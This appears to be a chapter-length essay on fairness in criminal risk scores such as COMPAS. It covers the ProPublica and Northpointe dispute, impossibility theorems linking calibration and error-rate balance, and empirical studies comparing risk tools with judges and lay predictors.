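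Both regressions can be right, because Black and white defendants with the same score were rearrested at similar rates, while Black defendants tended to have higher scores than white defendants with the same later outcome. Northpointe defended COMPAS on similar grounds, citing predictive parity, and the dispute over which standard should count soon became more important than any flaw in the data. Flores and colleagues also missed the 998 extra people, so their rearrest rates are too high.

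*Fairness Is More Than Algorithms* (Han, Greenewald and Shah, 2025) qualifies their conclusion. The study followed 8,690 of the Broward defendants from their release and compared new arrests over time among Black and white defendants in the same risk band. It found no significant difference among people with medium or high scores. In the low band, a difference became detectable after about nine months, and the share of Black defendants with a new arrest was eventually up to 6.5 percentage points higher than the share of white defendants. The difference remained among people with exactly the same score.

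Judged by arrests alone, low scores therefore slightly understated the risk for Black defendants. A reader of *Machine Bias* might expect the opposite. Han and colleagues suggest that unequal access to housing, jobs and support after release may be responsible, and that differences in policing may also contribute.

### The cause of the gap

Shane's book describes a parole tool that learned to copy racist behaviour from its training data. If she means COMPAS, ProPublica's study does not show that this happened. The reporters found unequal error rates in the tool's results but did not establish the cause. They had neither the full formula nor the data Northpointe used to build the tool.

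COMPAS also aims to predict new offences rather than copy the decisions of parole boards. Prejudice could still enter through the arrest records or the questionnaire. Brennan told ProPublica that it was difficult to build a score without items that can be correlated with race, such as poverty and joblessness. "If those are omitted from your risk assessment, accuracy goes down," he said. Even without prejudice from either source, a formula could produce unequal false positive rates when one group has a higher rearrest rate, as Black defendants did in Broward.

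ProPublica found the racial gap in false positives by comparing COMPAS scores with arrest records, without knowing the cause or relying on an analogy with other software. Earlier evaluators had scores and arrest records too, but no reason to compare false positives. Researchers at Florida State University studied COMPAS in Broward in 2010 and called its accuracy "equivalent" across races, but did not check whether it labelled the races differently. New York State's 2012 evaluation covered more than 16,000 probationers and did not examine race at all. ProPublica modelled its two-by-two tables on a 2006 study of 532 men in a work-release programme. In that study, Kevin Whiteacre of the Salvation Army showed that a rival tool wrongly classified 43% of Black men as high risk, compared with 28% of white men.

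## Two standards of fairness and why they conflict

Northpointe had disputed ProPublica's findings before publication, and in July 2016 it released a full reply, *COMPAS Risk Scales: Demonstrating Accuracy Equity and Predictive Parity*, by Tim Brennan, William Dieterich and Christina Mendoza. The paper analysed the same Broward defendants and reached the opposite conclusion. Among defendants labelled higher risk, 37% of Black defendants and 41% of white defendants had no new arrest, so by this measure the label was about equally reliable for both races.

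### One table, two denominators

Both sides counted the same mistakes but divided them by different totals.

| | Black | White |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged as higher risk, no new arrest | 805 | 349 |
| As a share of people with no new arrest | 44.8% of 1,795 | 23.5% of 1,488 |
| As a share of people flagged | 37.0% of 2,174 | 40.9% of 854 |
| Labelled low risk, new arrest | 532 | 461 |
| As a share of people with a new arrest | 28.0% of 1,901 | 47.7% of 966 |
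| As a share of people labelled low risk | 35.0% of 1,522 | 28.8% of 1,600 |

COMPAS flagged far fewer white defendants, so 349 mistakes are a large share of the flags on white defendants but a small share of the white defendants who did not reoffend. A defendant who will not reoffend can use ProPublica's percentage to see the chance of being wrongly flagged, while a judge who has just seen a flag can use Northpointe's to decide how far to trust it.

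Northpointe also reported that the area under the ROC curve was about 0.69 for both races. For each cutoff, an ROC curve plots the share of later-rearrested people whom the tool flags against the false positive rate. The area under the curve is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect tool. For a yes-or-no outcome, it equals concordance, the ranking measure that ProPublica used. Flores and colleagues obtained nearly the same figures, 0.69 for white defendants and 0.70 for Black defendants.

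A score can have equal areas under the ROC curve for two groups and still have very different error rates. At ProPublica's cutoff, COMPAS flagged 72% of the Black defendants who had a new arrest and 45% of those who did not (the false positive rate). For white defendants, the figures were 52% and 23.5%. These pairs of rates can be two points on almost the same curve. The same cutoff falls at a different point for each race because a larger share of Black defendants scored above it.

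Flores and colleagues used a regression to predict new arrests from race and the COMPAS score, following a standard check for bias in educational and psychological testing. The check tests whether a given score predicts the same performance in every group. They also tried a term for the product of race and score, which would show whether an extra point on the scale went with a larger increase in risk for one race.

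The odds of a new arrest rose 30% with each extra point, and neither term had a statistically significant effect. The raw rearrest rates for white and Black defendants were also fairly close: 73% and 75% in the high band, 53% and 56% in the medium band, and 29% and 35% in the low band. Flores and colleagues concluded that Black defendants' higher average scores reflected higher arrest rates and were not evidence of bias in the tool.

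The match was looser for violence. Among defendants with high scores for violent recidivism, 47% of Black and 38% of white defendants were later arrested for a violent offense. The race term in that regression was not significant either, but the difference may still be real, with the sample too small to confirm it.

### Calibration, predictive parity and error-rate balance

*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017), by the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova, defines calibration, under which a given score means the same rate of outcomes in every group, and two standards that depend on a cutoff score. Predictive parity requires equal positive predictive values across groups, and error-rate balance requires equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates. ProPublica found that COMPAS lacked error-rate balance. Northpointe defended COMPAS on the basis of predictive parity, and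 Flores and colleagues defended it on the basis of calibration.

A calibrated score can fail predictive parity. Each score corresponds to the same risk in every group, but the people flagged in one group may have higher scores than those flagged in another. Suppose a court flags everyone whose risk is above 50%, and flagged people score either 60% or 90%. If the flagged members of one group are split evenly between the two scores, 75% of them will have the outcome. If all the flagged members of another group score 60%, only 60% of them will.

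*Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026) offers a method for turning calibrated scores into decisions that satisfy predictive parity. It also guarantees that, with imperfect data, the groups' positive predictive values will differ by at most twice the largest calibration error. If no score is off by more than 3 percentage points, the gap cannot exceed 6 points.

In the Broward data, Chouldechova found that COMPAS was approximately calibrated and satisfied predictive parity at ProPublica's cutoff and every higher one, but failed error-rate balance at every cutoff she examined. She then proved that an imperfect score that satisfies predictive parity cannot also satisfy error-rate balance when the groups reoffend at different rates.

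### Chouldechova's identity

Among N defendants with a base rate of p, N × p will be arrested again. The tool misses a share of these equal to its false negative rate (FNR), so it correctly flags N × p × (1 − FNR) defendants.

The positive predictive value, PPV, fixes the number of mistaken flags for each correct one, at (1 − PPV)/PPV. With a PPV of 60%, for example, there are two mistaken flags for every three correct ones. Multiplying the correct flags by this ratio gives the total number of mistaken flags. Dividing that total by the N × (1 − p) people who will not have a new arrest gives the false positive rate, FPR:

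FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR)

N cancels out, so the size of the group does not matter. The COMPAS figures necessarily fit the formula because it only rearranges the table.

| | p/(1 − p) | (1 − PPV)/PPV | 1 − FNR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black defendants | 1.059 | 0.588 | 0.720 | 44.8% |
| White defendants | 0.649 | 0.691 | 0.523 | 23.5% |

If two groups have the same PPV and false negative rate but different base rates, only the first factor differs, so their false positive rates must differ. For example, if the Black defendants' PPV stayed at 63% and their false negative rate at 28%, but their base rate fell from 51% to the white defendants' 39%, their false positive rate would fall from about 45% to about 27%.

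That accounts for most of the gap that ProPublica found. The actual rate for white defendants is lower still, at 23.5%, mainly because COMPAS missed far more of the white defendants who had a new arrest. Correcting ProPublica's two-year file still leaves the base rates 13 points apart, so the conflict remains.

Under the formula, a tool with predictive parity could still have equal false positive rates if its false negative rates differed. Chouldechova calculated that in Broward, if the PPV for Black defendants equalled the 59% for white defendants, lowering Black defendants' false positive rate to the white level would raise their false negative rate to about 70%. The tool would then miss most of the Black defendants who were later arrested again.

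*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) works through an artificial case in which two groups have base rates of 50% and 30% and the score is calibrated by construction. With any shared cutoff, the false positive rate is higher in the 50% group and the false negative rate is higher in the 30% group. Changing the shared cutoff therefore cannot make these error rates equal across the groups.

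### The theorem of Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan

Chouldechova's result concerns people whom a tool sorts into two categories. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for the scores themselves, without any cutoff. They consider two groups and three conditions:

- Calibration within groups: of the people in each group who receive a score of v, a share v has the outcome. Of the Black defendants scored 30%, for example, 30% have a new arrest, and the same holds for white defendants.
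- Balance for the negative class: people who do not have the outcome receive the same average score in both groups.
- Balance for the positive class: people who do have the outcome receive the same average score in both groups.

The theorem is that a score can satisfy all three conditions only if the groups have equal base rates or the recorded facts allow perfect prediction, meaning that every combination of those facts carries a risk of exactly 0% or 100%.

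This calibration condition is stricter than Chouldechova's because the score must equal the actual rate. COMPAS scores are not probabilities, so an analyst would first have to replace each score with the arrest rate among people with that score.

The idea behind the proof takes only two equations. Suppose each group has 100 people, of whom 50 in one group and 30 in the other will have a new arrest. Calibration makes the scores in each group add up to the number of new arrests, because 20 people scored at 30%, for instance, contribute 6 to both totals. Let x be the average score of people without a new arrest and y the average score of people with one. The balance conditions make x and y the same in both groups, so:

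50x + 50y = 50

70x + 30y = 30

The first equation gives y = 1 − x. Putting that into the second gives 40x = 0, so x = 0 and y = 1. Everyone who will have a new arrest must score 100%, and everyone else must score 0%, which is perfect prediction. If the base rates were equal, the two equations would be identical, and many pairs of less extreme values would satisfy them.

Equal base rates make it possible to meet all three conditions but do not guarantee it. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that giving everyone the base rate as their score always meets them in this case. If 40% of each group will have a new arrest, everyone scores 40%. The score is calibrated and balanced, but it is useless to a judge because it is the same for every defendant.

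### How much conflict remains in practice

The theorem does not show that COMPAS was fair, or even as fair as it could have been, since a tool can have larger gaps than its base rates require. The theorem is also not an argument against algorithms in particular, because, as Kleinberg and colleagues note, it applies equally to human decision-makers' risk estimates. They make no recommendation about which condition to give up.

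It also assumes that a court or lender needs exact equality. In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) examined the effect of allowing small differences. They divided each rate into steps of one percentage point and counted the combinations that satisfy Chouldechova's identity. With no tolerance, solutions existed only where the base rates were equal. With a tolerance of 5 points for the false positive rate, false negative rate and PPV, many solutions existed even for groups whose base rates differed by almost 20 points.

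Broward's base rates of 51% and 39% fall within that range. Under the identity, Black and white defendants could have PPVs of 65% and 60%, false negative rates of 55% and 50%, and false positive rates of about 25% and 21%. No gap exceeds 5 points. But with these nearly equal rates, the tool would miss 55% of the Black defendants who had a new arrest, instead of 28%.

Bell and colleagues also searched five real datasets for sets of people a model could select without breaking the fairness limits. In Taiwanese loan data, where 21% of women and 24% of men defaulted, they found such sets whatever share of people they selected. In data on a German exam in Ukraine, where the outcome rates were 27% for rural pupils and 9% for urban pupils, they found none. Because the search used the actual outcomes, it shows that acceptable selections exist, but finding them before anyone has defaulted or sat the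 exam is much harder.

*Embracing Contradiction* (2025) argues that such results should make developers less worried about inconsistent fairness measures. The conflict remains, however, though it weakens gradually as the tolerances grow, according to *On Fairness and Calibration* (2017). *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) gives a minimum size for the gap that remains. If a score is calibrated in both groups, the weighted average of the two balance gaps, one among people with the outcome and one among people without it, must be at least the difference in base rates multiplied by the average distance between score and outcome. A person who scores 30% is 30 points away if they have no new arrest and 70 points away if they are arrested. If the base rates differ by 12 points and the average distance is 40 points, the minimum is 0.12 × 0.40, or about 5 points.

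A related formula measures how the unfairness divides between the two standards. Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, consider scores that are calibrated for the population as a whole, though not necessarily for each group. In words, their result is:

miscalibration between groups + imbalance between groups = mean squared error × difference in group share

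The mean squared error is the average squared distance between score and outcome. The difference in group share is a group's share of the people with the outcome minus its share of the people without it. In ProPublica's table, Black defendants make up 66% of the people who were arrested again and 55% of those who were not, a difference of about 12 points. Both terms on the left are weighted net totals, so unfairness in one direction can cancel unfairness in the other.

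Elzayn and Goldin also derive a version for tools with only two labels. By this measure, neither side's standard was fully met in ProPublica's table. Unequal error rates account for about 56% of the total. The other 44% comes from labels that meant different things for the two races, mainly the low-risk label, which was wrong more often for Black defendants.

The right-hand side shrinks as predictions improve, so better information can reduce the conflict. When Elzayn and Goldin trained models on the COMPAS data, the total fell as they added more facts about each person. Standard methods for making models fairer tended to reduce one kind of unfairness while increasing the other, and to increase the total because they made the predictions less accurate. These are net totals, so a more accurate tool could still be worse on one measure.

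Some other ways around the theorem depend on changing its assumptions:

- The outcome may be a quantity, such as the amount a borrower fails to repay, instead of a yes or no. Elzayn and Goldin construct an example in which an imperfect score for such an outcome meets both standards although the groups differ.
- Calibration may apply to the scores and error-rate balance to the decisions, which is the approach of *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020).
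- People may change their behaviour in response to the rule, so that base rates are no longer fixed. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) finds that predictive parity and error-rate balance can then sometimes coexist. If one group generally finds it costlier to comply, however, this requires higher stakes for that group.

Here is an example of the second of these. Suppose one group of 100 people has a base rate of 50%, with half scoring 80% and half scoring 20%. Another group of 100 has a base rate of 30%, with 38 people scoring about 63% and 62 scoring about 10%. All the scores are calibrated. With a cutoff of 50%, both groups have false positive and false negative rates of 20%. But the PPVs are 80% and 63%, so predictive parity fails. Few real groups will have scores that make their error rates match like this.

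### The case for equal error rates

ProPublica's finding troubles people because it concerns defendants who did not reoffend. Among them, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have been labeled higher risk. Kleinberg and colleagues express the same concern about unbalanced scores, writing that members of the higher-scoring group who do not have the predicted outcome "have done nothing to warrant these higher scores".

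Chouldechova shows how such labels lead to penalties. Suppose a court jails every flagged defendant for 30 days and releases everyone else. Among defendants who would not be arrested again, the racial gap in average jail time is 30 days multiplied by the difference in false positive rates. With the Broward figures, that is 30 × 0.213, so Black defendants in this group would spend about 6.4 more days in jail on average than white defendants.

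She also applied two invented sentencing rules, modelled on Pennsylvania's guidelines, to the Broward defendants. Under these rules, Black defendants would have received longer average sentences, both among people with a new arrest and among those without, except for the most serious charges, where the sample was small. Longer criminal records did not fully explain the difference in false positives. Among defendants with no new arrest, the odds of a medium or high score were still 1.72 times as high for Black defendants after she adjusted for age, sex, prior offences and type of charge. If a high score led to help instead of punishment, the same gap would favour Black defendants, so its moral importance depends on how the court uses the score.

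The legal scholar Deborah Hellman defends a related standard in her 2020 article *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*. She argues that predictive parity concerns what a judge should believe about a defendant, whereas fairness usually concerns what the judge does. She emphasizes the ratio of false positives to false negatives. In Broward, COMPAS made about 1.5 mistaken flags for each missed rearrest among Black defendants, and about 0.8 among white defendants. A court that accepted more mistaken flags to prevent one missed rearrest would give less weight to the liberty of the people flagged. Hellman treats unequal ratios as a reason to suspect unfairness but not as proof of it.

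However, a court can weigh the errors identically for everyone and still produce unequal ratios of mistaken detentions to missed rearrests. Suppose it detains every defendant whose risk of rearrest exceeds 50%, and all defendants have a risk of either 60% or 20%. One group has 50 people at each level. The court detains the 50 higher-risk people, 20 of whom would not have been rearrested, and releases the other 50, 10 of whom are rearrested, so the ratio is 2 to 1. Another group has 20 people at 60% and 80 at 20%, which gives 8 mistaken detentions and 16 missed rearrests, a ratio of 1 to 2. The ratios differ only because the groups contain different mixtures of risk.

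Error rates also depend on who else is in the group. If Broward police had arrested another 1,000 Black residents on minor charges, and all of them had received low scores and not reoffended, the Black false positive rate would have fallen from 45% to 29%. The same 805 people would still have been wrongly labeled high risk, so error rates cannot be the only standard of fairness.

In *Fairness in machine learning*, the philosopher Robert Long (2020) rejects equal false positive rates as a measure of fairness. He objects that researchers who speak of a "fairness tradeoff" assume that both measures capture something important. If equal false positive rates do not, failing to achieve them does not make a system less fair, although the theorem remains true.

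### The case for a single cutoff

Northpointe's defence rests on the idea that a label should mean the same thing for everyone. In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, first circulated in 2018, the computer scientists Sam Corbett-Davies and Sharad Goel go further and argue for estimating each person's risk as accurately as possible, then applying the same cutoff to everyone.

The cutoff follows from how a court weighs the two mistakes. If missing a new offence is k times as bad as detaining someone unnecessarily, the court should detain people whose risk is above 1/(1 + k). Chouldechova cites estimates of k from 2.6 to 15 or more, which imply cutoffs from about 28% down to about 6% or less. The value of k is a moral judgement that people will disagree about, but it gives no reason to use different cutoffs for Black and white defendants.

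Using a different cutoff for each group could equalise the error rates. A court would then release a Black defendant with a 55% risk and detain a white defendant with the same risk. Many people would consider that unfair, and it may be unlawful. The court would also release some riskier people while detaining some safer ones. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (*Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, 2017) used the Broward data to study this conflict between public safety and common fairness measures, and concluded that it can be large in practice.

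The philosopher Brian Hedden offers a thought experiment in favour of calibration in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, published in 2021. He imagines people in two rooms, each holding a coin whose chance of landing heads is known. A predictor gives each person a score equal to the chance for that person's coin. With some simple numbers, and a prediction of heads for any score above 50%, the results look like this:

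| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of heads | ten coins at 80%, ten at 20% | ten coins at 60%, ten at 40% |
| Expected base rate | 50% | 50% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 20% | 40% |
| PPV | 80% | 60% |

The predictor ignores the rooms and uses the best possible estimate for each person. Hedden thinks it is plainly fair to everybody, yet it violates error-rate balance and predictive parity. It satisfies calibration, so he concludes that calibration is the only standard criterion that fairness could require. Because the base rates are equal here, Kleinberg and colleagues' useless score would give everyone 50% and satisfy every condition. Making the predictor look fairer on the measures it violates would mean discarding information about the coins.

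Hedden's example shows that unequal error rates can occur without unfairness, but it doesn't show that a particular tool is fair. In the two rooms, the coins' chances are known, everyone agrees on the relevant facts, and nobody has tampered with the coins. A defendant's chance of arrest isn't known. The designers of a pretrial tool have to choose which facts to use, and the tool's outcome data can reflect unequal policing. Defendants' risks may also differ because of past injustice, which gives some people a reason to reject equal treatment of equal risks even when the estimates are perfect.

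Calibration is also too easy to satisfy. Corbett-Davies and Goel themselves warn that a lender could use coarse inputs to disadvantage a group while keeping its scores calibrated. Suppose two groups, A and B, each have 100 applicants, and the lender from the opening section rejects anyone whose default risk is above about 14%. In the north of a city, everyone has a risk of 5%. In the south, half the residents have high incomes and a risk of 5%, and half have low incomes and a risk of 25%. Most of group A lives in the north and most of group B in the south, but within each district the two groups have the same mix of incomes.

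| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants in the north | 80 | 20 |
| Applicants in the south with high incomes | 10 | 40 |
| Applicants in the south with low incomes | 10 | 40 |
| Approved by a score based on district alone | 80 | 20 |
| Approved by a score based on district and income | 90 | 60 |

The district score gives every southern applicant a risk of 15%, which is correct on average for both groups, so it is calibrated. But a lender using it refuses 40 applicants from group B who are as safe as anyone in the north. An honest lender would want to know applicants' incomes, because it is turning away profitable customers, but a prejudiced lender could deliberately leave incomes out and still pass a calibration test. Using the same cutoff for everyone would not help the 40, because the score puts their risk at 15%.

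Unequal error rates can therefore be useful evidence even if they are not unfair in themselves. In the district example, a large difference in how often the lender refused people who would have repaid could lead an auditor to the missing income data. In a pretrial tool, an auditor might trace a similar gap to bad outcome records or a poorly chosen input. If the auditor finds no such fault, the gap may come entirely from the base rates. A single cutoff therefore seems the better rule for decisions when the scores use good information and predict the right outcome. Error rates are better suited to checking whether the scores meet those conditions.

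The philosophical dispute remains open. *Is calibration a fairness requirement?* (2022) defines unfairness as "prima facie" wrongful discrimination, meaning discrimination that is wrong unless something else justifies it. On that definition, neither kind of gap is unfair until somebody explains why the treatment behind it is wrong. Others would let decision-makers choose a compromise. In 2025 Meike Zehlike and colleagues published a method, which Elzayn and Goldin describe, for adjusting an algorithm towards its user's preferred mixture of calibration and balance, but the user still has to justify that mixture.

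### Accurate scores and the warning from generators

The same conflict can arise in lending even when the scores are accurate, as they were by construction in the earlier example of two groups with average scores of 560 and 550. If the lender approved everyone, about 9% of the first group and 12% of the second would default. With a cutoff of 540 for both groups, the lender refuses about 14% of the first group's reliable payers and about 28% of the second's, so the false positive rate is about twice as high for the second group.

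An image generator's mistakes could not reveal this gap. When an image model draws a cat with six legs, it has made an error that a better model would avoid. The lender's model has not failed in this ordinary sense, so Shane's argument that both technologies fail for the same reasons does not apply here. Improving the lender's model might narrow the gap, but as long as the groups' default rates differ and prediction is imperfect, no score can satisfy every condition in the theorem.

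A paired test would miss the gap too, because identical files get identical decisions. The lender would need to estimate how many refused applicants would have repaid. Someone would still have to choose a standard of fairness before the lender could pass or fail.

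## Whether risk scores do better than judges

If a court stops using a risk score, a judge still has to decide whom to release, and will rely on some other estimate of risk. So the faults of COMPAS matter to policy only in comparison with what judges would do without it. In *Predictive AI is Terrible (just not as terrible as humans)*, the psychologist Michael Inzlicht complains that Narayanan and Kapoor's book attacks predictive AI for being imperfect instead of comparing it with people. He argues that human decisions are inconsistent and biased too, and that researchers can correct a biased algorithm more easily than a biased person.

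Studies of how well a score predicts rearrest, how it affects judges' decisions and how it affects racial gaps answer different questions. A score might predict rearrest better than judges do but change nothing because judges ignore it. It might also improve decisions overall without changing racial gaps.

### Formulas against professional judgement

In their rejoinder to ProPublica, Flores and colleagues wrote that actuarial tools, which combine facts by a fixed formula, predict reoffending more accurately than professional judgement alone, and that this was "no longer up for debate". They cited the psychologist Paul Meehl's 1954 work, a 2000 review by Grove and colleagues, and a 2009 review of predictions about sex offenders. A 2006 review of 41 studies found statistical methods "clearly superior" to clinicians at predicting violence and other crime.

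A formula has the advantage of giving a prior conviction the same weight in every case, whereas a judge may weigh it differently from one hearing to the next or react to a defendant's clothes. But this research mostly concerns unstructured judgement. Professionals who use a checklist of relevant facts also predict much better than those who don't, so part of the benefit comes from considering the right facts, which people can do without a computer.

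### Lay people against COMPAS

In 2018 Julia Dressel and the computer scientist Hany Farid challenged this view with research Dressel did for her undergraduate thesis at Dartmouth College. They recruited 400 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each participant read short descriptions of 50 real defendants from Broward County, including age, sex, current charge and criminal record, and predicted whether each defendant would reoffend within two years.

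The average participant was right about 62% of the time. Dartmouth College's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018) reports that pooling the participants' answers raised this to 67%, which was not a statistically significant improvement on COMPAS's 65.2%. The pooled answers and COMPAS agreed on 69.2% of the 1,000 defendants. These figures imply that both were wrong about the same 185 or so people.

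Each defendant received about 20 predictions. If 20 people who are each right 62% of the time made independent mistakes, their majority would be right about 86% of the time. The actual improvement was much smaller, which suggests that the participants tended to make the same mistakes, as one would expect if the descriptions lacked important facts.

Dressel and Farid also built a model that used only age and number of previous convictions. It reached 67% accuracy, according to Route Fifty's *A Popular Algorithm Is No Better at Predicting Crimes Than Random People* (2018). Farid called the pattern "kind of obvious", since young people with long records are the most likely to reoffend. Dressel concluded that the findings cast doubt on "the entire effort of predicting recidivism".

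That conclusion goes further than the evidence. The model with two facts is an actuarial formula too, and it was about 5 percentage points more accurate than the average participant. Its success is a reason to doubt that courts need a secret formula and a long questionnaire, but it doesn't support unaided judgement. COMPAS's maker, equivant, objected in its *Official Response to Science Advances* that most of the 137 items never enter the risk score. If so, the tool is simpler than Dressel and Farid described, but no more accurate.

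Holsinger, Lowenkamp and colleagues, in *A Rejoinder to Dressel and Farid*, argued that the experiment gave lay people unusual help. The descriptions contained little besides strong predictors of crime, whereas judges also read victims' statements and hear about families, jobs and health. Participants learned after each answer whether they had been right. They earned $1 for the task and another $5 if their accuracy exceeded 65%, and Holsinger and colleagues suspected that some had looked up the best predictors online. They also pointed out that COMPAS beat the average participant by a small but statistically significant margin.

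### Feedback and rare outcomes

Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, tested some of these objections. They randomly assigned 645 online participants to receive feedback or not, and collected 32,250 predictions from them. Participants estimated each defendant's probability of arrest, and the researchers counted any estimate above 50% as a prediction of arrest. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions for the Broward defendants.

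| | Any new arrest | New violent arrest |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 48% | 11% |
| Participants with feedback | 64% | 83% |
| Participants without feedback | 62% | 60% |
| COMPAS | 65% | 89% |
| Lin and colleagues' regression | 68% | 89% |
| Predicting no arrest for everyone | 52% | 89% |

When participants predicted any new arrest, the replication closely matched the original result, and feedback made little difference. Participants without feedback did badly at predicting violent arrests, which were much rarer, even though the instructions repeatedly gave the base rate. Missed arrests can account for at most 11 percentage points of their 40% error rate, so they wrongly predicted a violent arrest for at least 29% of the defendants.

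Predicting no violence for anyone would have matched COMPAS's 89% accuracy. Ranking is a better test when an outcome is rare, so Lin and colleagues measured what share of the later reoffenders were in the half of each group that participants or a formula ranked as riskiest. A random ranking would put 50% of them there.

They also ran this test on two other sets of records, which let them give participants ten more facts about subjects such as work and drug use. Among 1,954 people on probation, the half that participants ranked as riskier included 58% of those the authorities later sent back to custody. The figure was 74% for the LSI-R, a commercial risk tool, and 80% for a regression. Among 311 people under supervision in another state, it was 57% for participants, 62% for the LSI-R and 66% for the regression. The extra facts improved the regression's ranking but barely helped the participants.

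Judges rarely find out what happens to the people they release or detain, so the conditions without feedback resemble a courtroom more closely. Lin and colleagues suggest that courts could record judges' risk estimates and report the outcomes back to them. This might correct a tendency to overestimate risk, though they expect it would be harder to improve how judges rank defendants by risk.

Scientific American reported that researchers from the earlier study contested these results. Neither experiment involved judges, who have training and see the defendant in person. The dispute still matters in court, where experts must tell jurors or judges something they could not work out for themselves. *Applying the Rules of Evidence to Expert Testimony About Risk* notes that commentators have used Dressel and Farid's study to argue that risk tools are no more accurate than lay people. Lin and colleagues'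 results weaken that argument for rare outcomes such as violence.

### The New York bail simulation

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, compared an algorithm with real judges. They trained it on about 758,000 New York City bail cases from 2008 to 2013 and simulated a court that detained the defendants the algorithm ranked as riskiest. In simulations, crime could fall by up to 24.7% with no change in the detention rate, or detention could fall by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime.

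Suppose judges detain 250 of 1,000 defendants, and 100 of the 750 they release commit a new offence. With the largest simulated gains, a court could detain the same number and cut the offences to about 75, or keep the offences at 100 and detain only about 145 people, but it could not get both gains in full.

Kleinberg and colleagues dealt with selective labels by using the nearly random assignment of cases to compare lenient and strict judges, as in the contraction method described earlier. That method cannot evaluate releasing more people than the most lenient judges do, so estimates of very large cuts in detention depend more on assumptions.

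Judges also care about more than the outcome an algorithm predicts. A judge might release a risky defendant who has a sick child, which would be a mistake by the algorithm's measure. Kleinberg and colleagues checked some of these other aims and found that the algorithm could reduce every category of crime, including violent crime, while also reducing racial disparities. They could not check aims that were not recorded.

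In the main simulation, "crime" mainly means missed court dates, the only risk New York law allowed judges to consider. Texting defendants a reminder of their hearing might prevent some of these absences without detaining anyone.

The simulation also assumes that the court follows the algorithm. New York tried to put this kind of research into practice, and Ludwig and Mullainathan (2021) acknowledge the city's non-profit Criminal Justice Agency for helping the University of Chicago Crime Lab build an algorithm. But the state's bail reform then reduced the role of risk scores, according to Yale Scientific. The same article reports that Dressel objects to basing pretrial decisions on risk at all. In her view, then, better prediction would not justify detaining someone before trial.

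### Kentucky and Virginia

When real courts introduced scores, the gains were much smaller than in the New York simulation. Kentucky passed a law in 2011 that required judges to consider a risk assessment when setting bail. The legal scholar Megan Stevenson studied more than a million of the state's criminal cases in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018). Judges changed how they set bail, but the share of defendants released before trial rose only slightly. Missed court dates and pretrial crime also rose, and over time judges went back to their old habits.

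Stevenson and the economist Jennifer Doleac later examined Virginia, where judges receive risk scores when they sentence people convicted of certain felonies. Sentences became longer for defendants with high scores and shorter for those with low scores. But Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and judges seemed to use the scores less over time.

Age was part of the explanation. Young people are more likely to reoffend, so their age raises their risk scores, but Virginia's judges often gave them lighter sentences because they considered them less to blame. The judges may have known the risk and chosen leniency anyway, which a researcher who looked only at predictions would count as an error. Stevenson and Doleac think that earlier studies may have overestimated judges' prediction errors for this reason. Their point applies less directly to New York's bail decisions,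 because bail is not supposed to be a punishment, but sympathy for young defendants could still affect them.

Neither state assigned scores at random, so other changes in crime or policing could have affected the results. But Stevenson's and Doleac's findings fit a wider pattern. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024), a review of experiments in many fields, found that on average people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than either the people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better.

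### The Dane County trial

Dane County, Wisconsin, ran the first randomised trial of a risk score in real bail hearings. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, clerks calculated the Public Safety Assessment for each arrested person but gave the judge a printout only if the case number ended in an even digit. The printout included the scores and a recommendation, from the county's own decision table, for either cash bail or a "signature bond" (a signed promise to return to court).

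In *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) analysed 1,891 cases from the first year, with a year of follow-up for each. The rates below are calculated from their counts.

| | No score shown (943 cases) | Score shown (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Cash bail | 25.2% | 25.6% |
| Missed a court date | 29.3% | 29.7% |
| New criminal activity | 28.0% | 27.3% |
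| New violent criminal activity | 5.2% | 6.3% |

Chance alone could easily have produced each of these differences. The trial also measured the type of bail, which is not quite the same as detention. Some defendants pay cash bail and go home, while others with signature bonds stay in jail because immigration officials or another authority wants them held.

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) used a slightly updated version of the same data to measure how often the judge's decision differed from the recommendation. They differed in 30.1% of cases when the judge had not seen the recommendation and in 24.5% when the judge had. Showing the judge the recommendation therefore raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points, or about one decision in 18.

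Most of the remaining departures were lenient. When the judge saw a recommendation for cash bail, 162 of 335 cases ended with a signature bond. When the recommendation was for a signature bond, only 70 of 613 cases ended with cash bail. The overall rate of cash bail hardly changed because the judge followed both kinds of advice slightly more often.

### Did the judge make fewer mistakes?

Ben-Michael and colleagues consider two kinds of mistake: requiring cash bail from someone who would have behaved well on a signature bond, and giving a signature bond to someone who then missed court or committed a crime. Because of selective labels, nobody can count all the mistakes of the first kind, but the random assignment lets researchers estimate how the total number of mistakes changed.

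Because the clerks used case numbers, about the same share of people in each group would have offended if released on a signature bond. Suppose the rate of cash bail stays the same, but one more person offends after getting a signature bond. Then there must be one fewer potential offender among the people given cash bail, and one more person there who did not need it. The judge has made two extra mistakes. So:

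change in mistakes = change in cash bail + 2 × change in signature bonds followed by an offence

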